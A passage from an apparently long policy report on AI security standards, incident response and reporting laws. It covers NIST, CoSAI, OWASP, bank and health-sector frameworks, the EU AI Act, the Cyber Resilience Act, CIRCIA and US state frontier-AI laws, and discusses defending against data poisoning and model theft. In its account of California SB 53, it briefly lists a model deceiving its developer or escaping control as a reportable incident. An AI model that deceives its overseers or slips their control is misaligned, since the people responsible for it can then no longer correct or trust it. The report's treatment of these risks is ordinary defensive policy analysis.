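- Recovery has to produce evidence for those who oversee the system as well as a repaired system.
- Investigators can't reconstruct events unless someone recorded beforehand what they would need to reproduce them.

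Saul, by contrast, held that responding to AI incidents was the same planning applied to new equipment and new kinds of failure, not a new discipline. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Saul and Lambros would both keep SP 800-61's basic cycle and all three speakers worried about missing records. Their agreement supports NIST's plan to revise the guide rather than replace it.

### The Coalition for Secure AI and other groups

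One industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), had already adapted the guide. CoSAI is a project of OASIS, a nonprofit that develops open technical standards, and its founding sponsors in 2024 included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) came out less than seven months after NIST finished the third revision of SP 800-61 and more than six months before NIST's workshop.

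The framework adds AI-specific work to each function in NIST's guide. For the poisoned fraud model, the bank would start from an inventory of its models and datasets, which it should have made in advance. It would switch to a safe earlier copy of the model, find out how the false records got in, and retrain from data it trusts. Before putting the model back into use, it would test accuracy and fairness. Afterwards it would update its plans and share the attackers' methods with others, without identifying the victim.

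The framework includes a sample chart that assigns duties, which CoSAI expects each organisation to adapt. When the bank takes a model offline, an AI engineer does the work and an incident commander is accountable for the decision. The commander consults the lawyers and keeps the communications staff informed. The framework also has six step-by-step playbooks for particular attacks, including data poisoning and planting false memories in an agent.

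Its case studies give the advice weaker support. Four of the five concern attacks that researchers devised and demonstrated. The fifth is the 2019 Capital One data breach, in which an intruder took customer records from cloud storage but did not attack an AI system. The case studies therefore leave Nelson's question about real incidents largely unanswered. That doesn't make the advice wrong, since security advice shouldn't have to wait for disasters.

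OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on large language models. Volunteers write the list, and the foundation's money comes largely from members, events and corporate sponsors. The list is probably popular partly because a software team can read it in an afternoon.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, its partner for electrical technology, use a more formal process in which national standards bodies vote on each text. Employers usually pay for the participating experts' time. Their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. No such certificate is available for the NIST, CoSAI or OWASP texts described here. Unlike those groups, ISO charges for its standards.

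The federal government pays for NIST's texts, but NIST staff don't write all of them. Seven of the AI profile's nine authors worked for the nonprofit MITRE and two for NIST. CoSAI's authors come largely from member companies. Its rules let them use AI models for early drafts, which human experts then revise.

Official use of the industry texts is uneven. For its May workshop, NIST borrowed a definition of an attack on AI from a playbook by CISA's program for working with companies. Raunak and Cihon also listed some existing resources, including ISO/IEC 25870, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, and guides from Japan's AI Safety Institute and IQT, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. They did not include CoSAI's framework or OWASP's list. So far, CoSAI seems to have built on NIST's work more than NIST has built on CoSAI's.

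### Thousands of recommendations

So many groups publish AI guidance that organisations receive far more advice than they can follow. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes how researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, collected 52 guidance documents and found more than 7,700 recommendations, about 150 per document. They condensed these to 258, or one for about every 30 originals. That ratio overstates pure repetition, because the researchers probably also merged advice that was similar but not identical. It still suggests that a company reading its tenth guide would learn little from it.

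CSET also found that documents sometimes conflict, which is worse for readers than repetition because they have to choose which guidance to follow. For example, an incident responder might want a hospital to keep every question that doctors ask an AI system, while a privacy officer might want the hospital to delete the questions quickly because they describe patients.

CoSAI sorts incidents into four groups in its framework's summary and into five different groups a few pages later. Response teams that used different schemes could not easily compare their incident records.

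The gap between principle and practice is a harder problem than the overlap. Crichton and colleagues found that many guides set goals without explaining how to reach them, a concern also raised by people at a 2024 CSET workshop on AI in critical infrastructure. The researchers gathered more than 1,200 resources and arranged them by task, stage of adoption and the team likely to do the work. They credit OWASP and NIST, among others, with guides that connect principles to practical steps, though each guide covers only part of the subject.

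CSET's guide does not adapt its advice to particular sectors, and its researchers warn that detailed recommendations go out of date fastest. NIST faces the same choice between general and detailed advice. Its profile contains broad outcomes that should last, and its overlays are meant to contain the detail. This is sensible, but organisations won't get the full benefit until both are finished.

### Expertise and self-interest

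Companies have much of the knowledge needed to write a good standard. Amazon's response team works on customers' incidents around the clock, while a NIST scientist may never have handled one. AI developers know what their systems can record and how quickly they can withdraw a faulty model. An official writing the rules alone might require logs that no product can generate. Companies can also move faster, as CoSAI did with its framework.

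Companies that help write standards may favour rules that are easy for them to follow. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by leading AI developers. He also chairs the expert group drafting a US standard for frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage the risks of their most capable models. His experience clearly qualifies him, but the companies behind the Forum would be the main users of the standard and have an interest in requirements that match what they already do.

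Security vendors have a different incentive, because a long list of risks and duties helps them sell products. They may therefore prefer demanding rules to easy ones. Lambros co-leads OWASP's list of risks for language models, contributes to CoSAI, works on standards for Zenity and spoke at NIST's workshop. His many roles may reflect a shortage of people who know the subject, but they also mean that several documents that seem independent can share an author. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

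A speaker can be biased without acting in bad faith. All of Saul's advice was for Amazon's customers, whom he told to make the inventories, keep the logs and plan the shutdowns. His team helps customers with their share of security, so this focus is natural. But a cloud company could also switch on more logging by default, which he did not mention in his slides. If NIST based its guide mainly on such presentations, customers could end up with most of the work. NIST still has to settle how to divide duties between developers and the organisations that use their models.

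The boldest proposal for new legal duties at the workshop came from Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University, whose abstract recommended a federal database of AI incidents with mandatory disclosure. The abstracts from Zenity, CrowdStrike and Amazon concentrated on how organisations should prepare for and investigate incidents. The difference shows why the choice of speakers matters, but it is weak evidence of self-interest by the companies, because NIST had asked their speakers about incident response and Turri's session about existing guidance.

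NIST is partly protected from capture by industry because it publishes drafts, takes comments from anyone and keeps control of the final text. These safeguards work best if people with other interests take part. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026) argued that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. NIST had invited critical infrastructure organisations to the May workshop, but none of the speakers and panelists it listed came from a bank, a hospital or a utility. Unlike a large bank, a small water utility usually can't pay someone to read drafts and follow a Slack channel for a year, but its suppliers may later ask it to accept the result in a contract.

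## Rules for banks and hospitals

Finance and health care have each adapted general AI security advice into their own documents. Banks have the more detailed framework, and examiners can ask them how they control their AI. In health care, the strictest requirements apply to the companies that make AI medical devices, not to the hospitals that use them.

### Who wrote the financial framework

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, examines national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise most other banks, and the National Credit Union Administration supervises credit unions. These agencies already coordinated with the Treasury and state regulators through a government committee on financial infrastructure. Companies had their own body, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council.

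The two bodies formed a joint group of bank executives and regulators to look for gaps in how the industry managed AI. In *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, the U.S. Treasury promised six resources during February 2026, mainly to help small and mid-sized institutions. The first two, a shared vocabulary and a risk framework, came out on February 19, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). The industry council released the other four in late March.

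Financial companies and their trade associations did much of the writing. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, published the framework after more than 100 financial institutions worked on it. The American Bankers Association co-wrote two of the later resources and the bank PNC co-wrote another, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). The Treasury's backing gave these texts official standing that a trade association alone could not have given them.

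Two of the March resources are about attacks made with AI. One describes ten tactics against systems that check people's identities, and the other covers fraud, including how to respond to deepfakes. Of the remaining two, one is about explaining a model's output, and the other is about a "nutrition label" that rates the quality of the data an AI system uses.

The vocabulary, called the AI Lexicon, gives lawyers, engineers and regulators common definitions. If a bank's contract requires a supplier to "red-team" its fraud model, the bank might expect testers to try to fool the model, while the supplier might test only whether outsiders can break into its network. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to distinguish these two kinds of test in a glossary of its own.

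### 230 control objectives

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework keeps the four functions of NIST's AI framework and adds 230 more detailed control objectives. Each describes a policy, process or practical step that should reduce a risk. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) counts 81 objectives under govern, 47 under map, 59 under measure and 43 under manage. KPMG helped write the framework and sells advice on using it. The framework covers fairness, privacy, data quality and legal compliance as well as security.

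A firm first answers a questionnaire about its use of AI, including how much it depends on outside suppliers and how sensitive its data is. The answers place it in one of four stages. Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* gives the number of objectives for each stage.

| Stage | Typical use of AI | Control objectives |
|---|---|---|
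| Initial | Few AI features, none in critical functions | 21 |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks without sensitive data | 126 |
| Evolving | Wider use that influences some outcomes | 193 |
| Embedded | Autonomous decisions in critical functions | 230 |

The number of objectives rises sixfold between the first two stages. A small bank whose staff use AI only to draft internal memos would probably be at the second stage, with 126 objectives. If it then bought a fraud filter that reads customers' payments, it could move up to 193 because it would be handling sensitive data. That is 84% of the number for a global bank that uses AI everywhere. The framework adapts its advice to each stage, so the small bank can meet many objectives more simply. But the stage depends on what the bank does with AI, and a bank with 40 employees may not have anyone who can work through 193 objectives.

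Suppose the bank wants to buy the filter from its core processor, the company that runs its account records. Objective Govern 6.1.1, which Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) summarizes, calls for a process to evaluate and select outside AI products. The criteria must cover security, privacy, due diligence and contracts.

The bank could begin with a one-page procedure that names the officer who approves AI purchases and lists the questions to ask. The officer would ask the processor where the model runs, whether it learns from the bank's customer data, and how the processor checks new training records for poisoning. The contract could require prompt notice of any incident and let the bank switch the filter off. The officer would file the answers, the approval and the contract so an examiner could see what the bank had done. Under another objective, Manage 3.1.5, the bank keeps monitoring the supplier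 and its compliance with the contract.

The framework's reference guide gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, according to KPMG. That makes 1,150 sample controls in all. A small bank still has to choose among them, but it doesn't have to write its own.

The samples don't give the bank more bargaining power. A processor with hundreds of customers is unlikely to rewrite its contract for one of them, and the officer may not know enough about AI to spot a poor answer. EconoTimes' *Gould Asks Congress to Consider Three Changes to U.S. Bank Oversight* (2026) reported that Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, has asked Congress to address the oversight of core processors and other outside providers. Direct oversight of processors could help small banks more than another set of questions, because one examination would benefit all of a processor's customers.

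### How examiners add pressure

The framework is voluntary for banks, but examiners can read a bank's internal records, question its staff and lower its management rating, which can delay a merger or a new branch. A bank that has to justify its choice of fraud filter will find it easier to use a published method with sample evidence than to create its own. Examiners who see many banks using the framework may then ask why another bank doesn't.

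ZwillGen, a law firm, calls the voluntary framework "soft law" and expects it to become a reference in examinations, internal audits and supplier contracts, even if no regulator formally adopts it. The Cyber Risk Institute told the Financial Stability Board that the framework provides "clear evidentiary expectations" for financial institutions and their regulators.

In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC updated their guidance on managing the risks of models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized this exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves.

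The OCC partly filled that gap on November 4, 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework uses the new federal term "Super Intelligence" and has 16 components, including cybersecurity, testing and supplier risk. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to look at what could go wrong rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

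The OCC's framework officially creates no expectations for banks, and the agency does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably read it closely anyway. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, says the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider.

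Supervision is getting lighter, however. In September 2026, Gould said he was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at a bank (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). The OCC had already eased fixed examination requirements for its smallest banks in fall 2025 (Newsroom America, 2026, *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation*). Examiners with less time will probably ask fewer questions about AI, and small banks may feel little pressure to use a framework that the Treasury promoted largely to help them. State regulators may make up for some of this, since they look to such guidance for emerging best practices (Lowenstein, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*).

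### What regulators told Congress

The heads of the OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator testified before the House Financial Services Committee on December 1, 2026, along with Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. A week earlier, the Treasury's financial crimes unit had taken systems offline after an intruder got into part of its network. Representative Pete Sessions asked the regulators about cyberattacks and the safety of government databases.

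According to Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, the regulators' answers were mostly about their own agencies' computers. Gould described the OCC's new technology and security chiefs and its close review of its public websites. John Crews, the credit union regulator, said his agency's cyber audits had gone well and its proposed budget included more money for security. Travis Hill of the FDIC said his agency was "very focused" on changing threats.

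Bowman, who said the most about banks, told the committee that the Federal Reserve works closely with them to understand how they use AI models to find and fix vulnerabilities. Bracken's account of the exchange includes no figures on AI-driven attacks against banks and no new requirements. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the regulators took cyber threats seriously enough and promised changes once her party takes control of the House in January 2027.

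In its May 2026 risk report, the OCC warned that AI was making attacks on banks faster, larger and more sophisticated, and letting less skilled criminals take part, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The Cyber Risk Institute argues that manual patching can no longer keep pace with AI models that find flaws quickly. If it is right, a bank could follow the procedures in its framework carefully and still install fixes too late.

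### The health sector's guides

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a government-recognized advisory body, is the health industry's counterpart to the financial council. Its cybersecurity group has more than 480 member organizations, according to the council's *Health Sector Publishes AI Cyber Third Party Guide*. In October 2024 the group set up an AI task group of 115 healthcare organizations, 24x7 reported. The task group split the subject into parts and decided to publish its advice in stages, starting with previews in November 2025.

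The Health Sector Coordinating Council's main guide on governance followed in 2026. According to Paone (2026), in *AHA promotes new AI cybersecurity guide from Health Sector Coordinating Council*, the 87-page guide covers clinical and operational uses of AI, with attention to data poisoning and model drift. The council has also published a guide to AI from outside suppliers, which is a sensible priority because hospitals buy far more AI than they build. A supplier's failure can also do hospitals serious damage. In 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country.

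Like the banks, the Health Sector Coordinating Council wrote a glossary. It wanted clinical, compliance and technical staff to use the same terms for contracts and patient safety, according to its *Health Sector Publishes AI Cybersecurity Governance Framework* (2026). A radiologist might call a scan-reading model "validated" because it reliably found tumors in a study, while a security officer would want to know whether anyone had tried to fool it.

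Health-ISAC, the sector's information sharing center, works alongside the council and focuses more on current threats. Its recent resources include a paper on the supply chain and supplier risks of frontier AI. Its chief security officer, Errol Weiss, has complained that legal risks keep companies from discussing incidents frankly, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

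### What the FDA requires of device makers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, and its requirements have legal force. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security conditions for new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The maker of a scan-reading system that meets this description must give the FDA:

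- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it first
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and a commitment to supply updates
- a list of the software components in the device

When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, a hospital that has the component list can check whether its scanner contains that software.

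These conditions apply to all connected devices, with or without AI. For AI devices, the FDA also lets a maker submit a plan that describes future changes to its model and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can retrain the model within those limits without a new application. This speeds up repairs after poisoning or drift if the plan covers that kind of retraining. In January 2025, the FDA also issued draft guidance that asks makers of AI devices to consider data poisoning, model theft and inputs designed to cause wrong answers, and companies seeking approval have good reason to follow it even as a draft.

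Much of a hospital's AI falls outside the requirements. Software that schedules operating rooms or handles bills generally isn't a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it. The 2023 conditions also don't apply to a scanner that the FDA cleared earlier, unless the maker changes it enough to need a new review.

### Why finance is ahead

A bank loses money directly when a criminal gets past its fraud model, so it can compare the cost of security with the losses prevented. A hospital must weigh spending on security against spending on nurses and beds, and the benefit of security is harder to show.

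Supervision adds to the difference between banks and hospitals. Bank examiners visit before anything has gone wrong, while the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces rules on protecting patient records, mostly investigates hospitals after a complaint or a breach. The FDA oversees the maker of the scan reader but not the hospital's network, so no single regulator regularly checks how the scan reader and the network work together.

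Hospitals also keep expensive machines for many years, sometimes long after the maker has stopped updating the software. A bank can usually patch a server overnight, but a hospital generally has to wait for the maker to test a fix, because an untested change could make a scanner unsafe. The hospital then has to find a time when no patient needs the machine. Until then, its best option may be to separate the scanner from the rest of the network.

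Finance also has a longer history of sharing threat information. Banks founded FS-ISAC, their information sharing center, in 1999, about a decade before Health-ISAC began. The same criminals often try one bank after another, so a warning from the first can help the rest within hours. Two years before the Treasury's framework, FS-ISAC's *Financial Services and AI* (2024) introduced papers on defending against AI threats, judging suppliers of generative AI and setting rules for employees' use of it. FS-ISAC's *Responsible AI Principles* (2024) added advice on privacy, bias and reliability. FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025) announced that a British financial industry group had published its own review of AI guidance.

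### Small banks and rural hospitals

Even in finance, sharing is weakest for the fraud data that small banks need most. In 2024 the U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity* found that firms shared too little of this data. Large banks can train anti-fraud AI on their own long records of past transactions, while smaller ones generally lack both the data and the expertise to build it. A warning about a new scam helps a small bank's staff, but it can't replace the millions of past payments needed to train a model.

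A small bank therefore usually has to buy its model. This can make slow poisoning harder, because one criminal ring's false records will have little effect on a model trained on data from hundreds of banks. But if an attacker corrupts the shared model, every bank that uses it has the same weakness. The Cyber Risk Institute warns that a failure in a widely used model could spread through the financial system, and it doubts that practices inside individual institutions can fully address such risks.

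Regulators have tried to ease supervision of community banks. The OCC has a separate supervision line for banks with less than $30 billion in assets and tells examiners to adjust their AI reviews to a bank's size. Gould says that almost half of community banks have closed since the financial crisis, and he sees heavy regulation as a burden on the rest. Lighter examinations save these banks money, but a bank without AI specialists also loses an outside check on its supplier.

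Rural hospitals face the same shortage of expertise, and they don't have regular examiners. A large hospital group can assign a committee to the health council's 87-page guide, but the person who reads it at a rural hospital may also run the network, repair printers and take calls when the records system fails. Such a hospital would probably benefit more from a supplier that ships its scan reader with logging and automatic updates turned on, or from a larger hospital that shares its security staff.

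When the U.S. Treasury presented the framework in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, it said it wanted "quicker and more widespread adoption of AI". But it set no target for how many small institutions should use the framework and provided no way to count those that do. Without a count, the Treasury will find it hard to tell whether community banks are following the framework or just buying more AI.

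## Where the law requires standards and reports

The European Union gives some security standards legal effect and requires companies to report certain AI incidents and software flaws. Britain's security rules for AI are voluntary, although a British code became the basis of a European standard. In 2022, the United States Congress ordered an incident-reporting rule for critical sectors, but the rule has not taken effect. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest AI developers.

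### From a British code to a European standard

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for views on a draft AI security code in 2024. It received 123 responses, mostly from organisations, and 80% supported its plan, DSIT reported. The draft had 12 principles, and the final version added one on disposing of old data and models. Published on January 31, 2025, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) follows an AI system through five stages:

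- **Design:** train staff to recognise AI threats, build the system to withstand attack, assess the risks, and keep people responsible for it.
- **Development:** keep track of models and data, secure the computers and the supply chain, document data and prompts, and test the system.
- **Deployment:** tell users how the system uses their data and how it can fail.
- **Maintenance:** supply security updates and monitor the system's behavior.
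- **End of life:** delete data and models securely.

The principles contain 72 detailed provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements and those that use "should" are recommendations, but the code is voluntary, so even the requirements bind only those who choose to follow it.

The government planned from the start to take the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three standards bodies that EU law recognises. ETSI's committee on securing AI published the text as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards bodies from more than 30 European countries then gathered comments on it, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). ETSI adopted the result as a European standard, EN 304 223, on December 8, 2025, just over ten months after the code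 came out. ETSI moved faster than NIST, whose AI cybersecurity profile is still a draft, partly because ETSI started with a finished text.

ETSI hardly changed the requirements. It removed wording specific to Britain and used a different definition of AI. ETSI (2025) also linked the code's roles to those in the EU AI Act to show when a "developer" is a "provider" under the Act and when a "system operator" is a "deployer".

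The April specification listed documents by NIST, OWASP, Google and others as necessary for applying it. The final standard makes them optional reading, so a company doesn't have to work out what conformity with Google's framework would involve. It also refers to a separate guide for assessing whether a system conforms. ETSI still explains the category of end-users by referring to "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the text's origin.

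A bank that trains and runs its own fraud model is both a developer and a system operator under the standard. It must check its data again when it revises the model in response to continuous learning, and log what users and the system do. The standard recommends, but does not require, analysing those logs for signs of drift or poisoning. An auditor could confirm that the bank checked its data, but the standard does not specify a check that would catch slow poisoning of that data by a criminal ring.

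The bank would also need to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities and have a tested plan for AI incidents. The standard does not require the bank to report incidents to any authority.

European standards bind national standards bodies, which had until September 30, 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). Companies don't have to follow the standard unless a customer writes it into a contract. DSIT has promised to update its code to match, so British companies should eventually have one set of requirements instead of two.

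### How the EU AI Act uses standards

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts many of its strictest duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered models, manipulated inputs and attacks that extract confidential information.

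The word "appropriate" is too vague for an engineer to build to, so the Act relies on harmonised standards to supply the detail. The European Commission requests a standard from a European standards body and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method but must show that it is good enough, so most suppliers will probably choose the standard.

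The high-risk category covers only some AI in critical sectors. It includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and systems that decide who gets credit. It also includes AI in many products that already need outside safety approval, such as medical devices. A model that monitors water pressure for safety would probably count, and so would most models that read medical scans. The bank's fraud model would not, because the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its credit category.

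EN 304 223 is an official European standard, but not a harmonised one. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EVS, 2025), lists no EU directive or regulation connected to it. ETSI promotes the standard's "alignment" with the AI Act, and following it should help a supplier prepare for the Act. But it doesn't give the supplier the legal presumption of conformity, and a hospital that reads "European standard" in a sales brochure could easily assume it does.

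The Commission asked the other two recognised bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the Act's standards. Their joint committee has drafted a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, closely follows the list of attacks in Article 15 and includes objective criteria for judging technical solutions. The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. A scan reader's supplier would therefore need other standards for matters such as passwords and network protection.

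According to DIN, the project began in October 2024, and the German public could comment on the draft until July 15, 2026. DIN charges about €150 for a copy of the draft, while ETSI's standards are free to download.

CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to publish AI standards sooner. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the vote, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. Skipping the vote saves months, but if a small supplier points out that a test is unworkable, the test may still appear in the first edition, which companies will use when the law takes effect.

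The EU has also postponed the duties themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028, under the amended *Article 113*.

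The delay gives the committees time to finish the standards and suppliers time to use them. It also leaves more systems exempt after the rules take effect, because the Act generally does not cover high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. A water utility that buys a pressure-monitoring model in early 2027 could run it for a decade without the supplier having to meet Article 15.

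### Serious incidents and exploited flaws in Europe

Suppliers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occur. Under the Act, these include incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The supplier has to report once it finds a likely link between its system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure.

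An accident can trigger this duty as easily as an attack, and an attack that does no serious harm may not trigger it. The duty will have little practical effect before December 2027 because the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to protect the model and the computers that hold it, and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail. For example, it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

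Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to most products with software, whether or not they contain AI. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. Most of the Act's other duties start on December 11, 2027, according to Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024).

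A water utility's engineers might use a remote-access program to adjust pumps from home. If the program's maker learns that intruders are using a flaw in it, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go through one platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

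The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report flaws that intruders have exploited, whether or not the intruders used an AI model to find them, so it is well suited to attacks made with AI. But a maker doesn't have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, even if a widely available model could find it in an afternoon. The Act doesn't cover medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

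### America's unfinished reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, is the broadest American counterpart. According to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data…*, CIRCIA was partly meant to fill a gap left by a 2015 law, which protects companies that share threat information but does not require them to report incidents.

Under CIRCIA, companies in critical sectors will have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties begin only after CISA issues a final rule that defines which companies and incidents they cover.

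CISA published a proposed incident reporting rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. It planned public meetings for March 2026, but a funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security delayed them until June. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target, which CISA also missed. The rule reached the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

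The main dispute is over how many companies the rule should cover. The proposal would apply to an estimated 316,244 organisations, including water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. CISA put the cost to industry at $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $4,400 per organisation. That average doesn't reflect the burden on a small utility, where the same few people would have to write the report and restore the water supply during an incident.

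Many commenters asked for a narrower rule. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, thought the June meetings offered clues to how CISA might settle the main disputes. But the government has not released the final text, and the law firm Wiley wrote in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it was unclear how much CISA had changed the proposal.

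CIRCIA's enforcement is fairly mild, and the law sets no fine for a late report. If CISA thinks a company has failed to report, it can ask the company for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can seek a court order.

### State laws for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models with very large amounts of computing power. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering. Each company chooses its own protections, but the state can fine it for breaking its published framework.

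Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include losing control of a model, if this causes injury or death, and a model deceiving its developer in ways that substantially increase catastrophic risk. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. This gap is surprising in a security law, because a thief may not use the weights for months, and other developers would want to know the method of theft immediately.

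New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish similar frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks' cybersecurity in the state.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which no earlier state law did, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike an incident report, an audit could reveal weak protection of model weights before anyone steals them.

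The penalties and deadlines in the European, federal, California and New York laws differ widely.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Serious incident, such as a death or lasting disruption of infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Set by each EU country |
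| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report later | National response team and ENISA | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
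| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA | Subpoena, then court action |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a public safety authority in urgent cases | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

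Slow poisoning of a bank's fraud model would trigger few of these duties. European law doesn't class the model as high-risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies sell rather than software a bank builds for itself. The state laws apply to developers of frontier models. CIRCIA might cover the incident if the losses were large enough, depending on the final rule. Most of these laws were written for break-ins or disasters, so they may produce little information about less noticeable attacks on AI systems.

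### Should reporting be compulsory?

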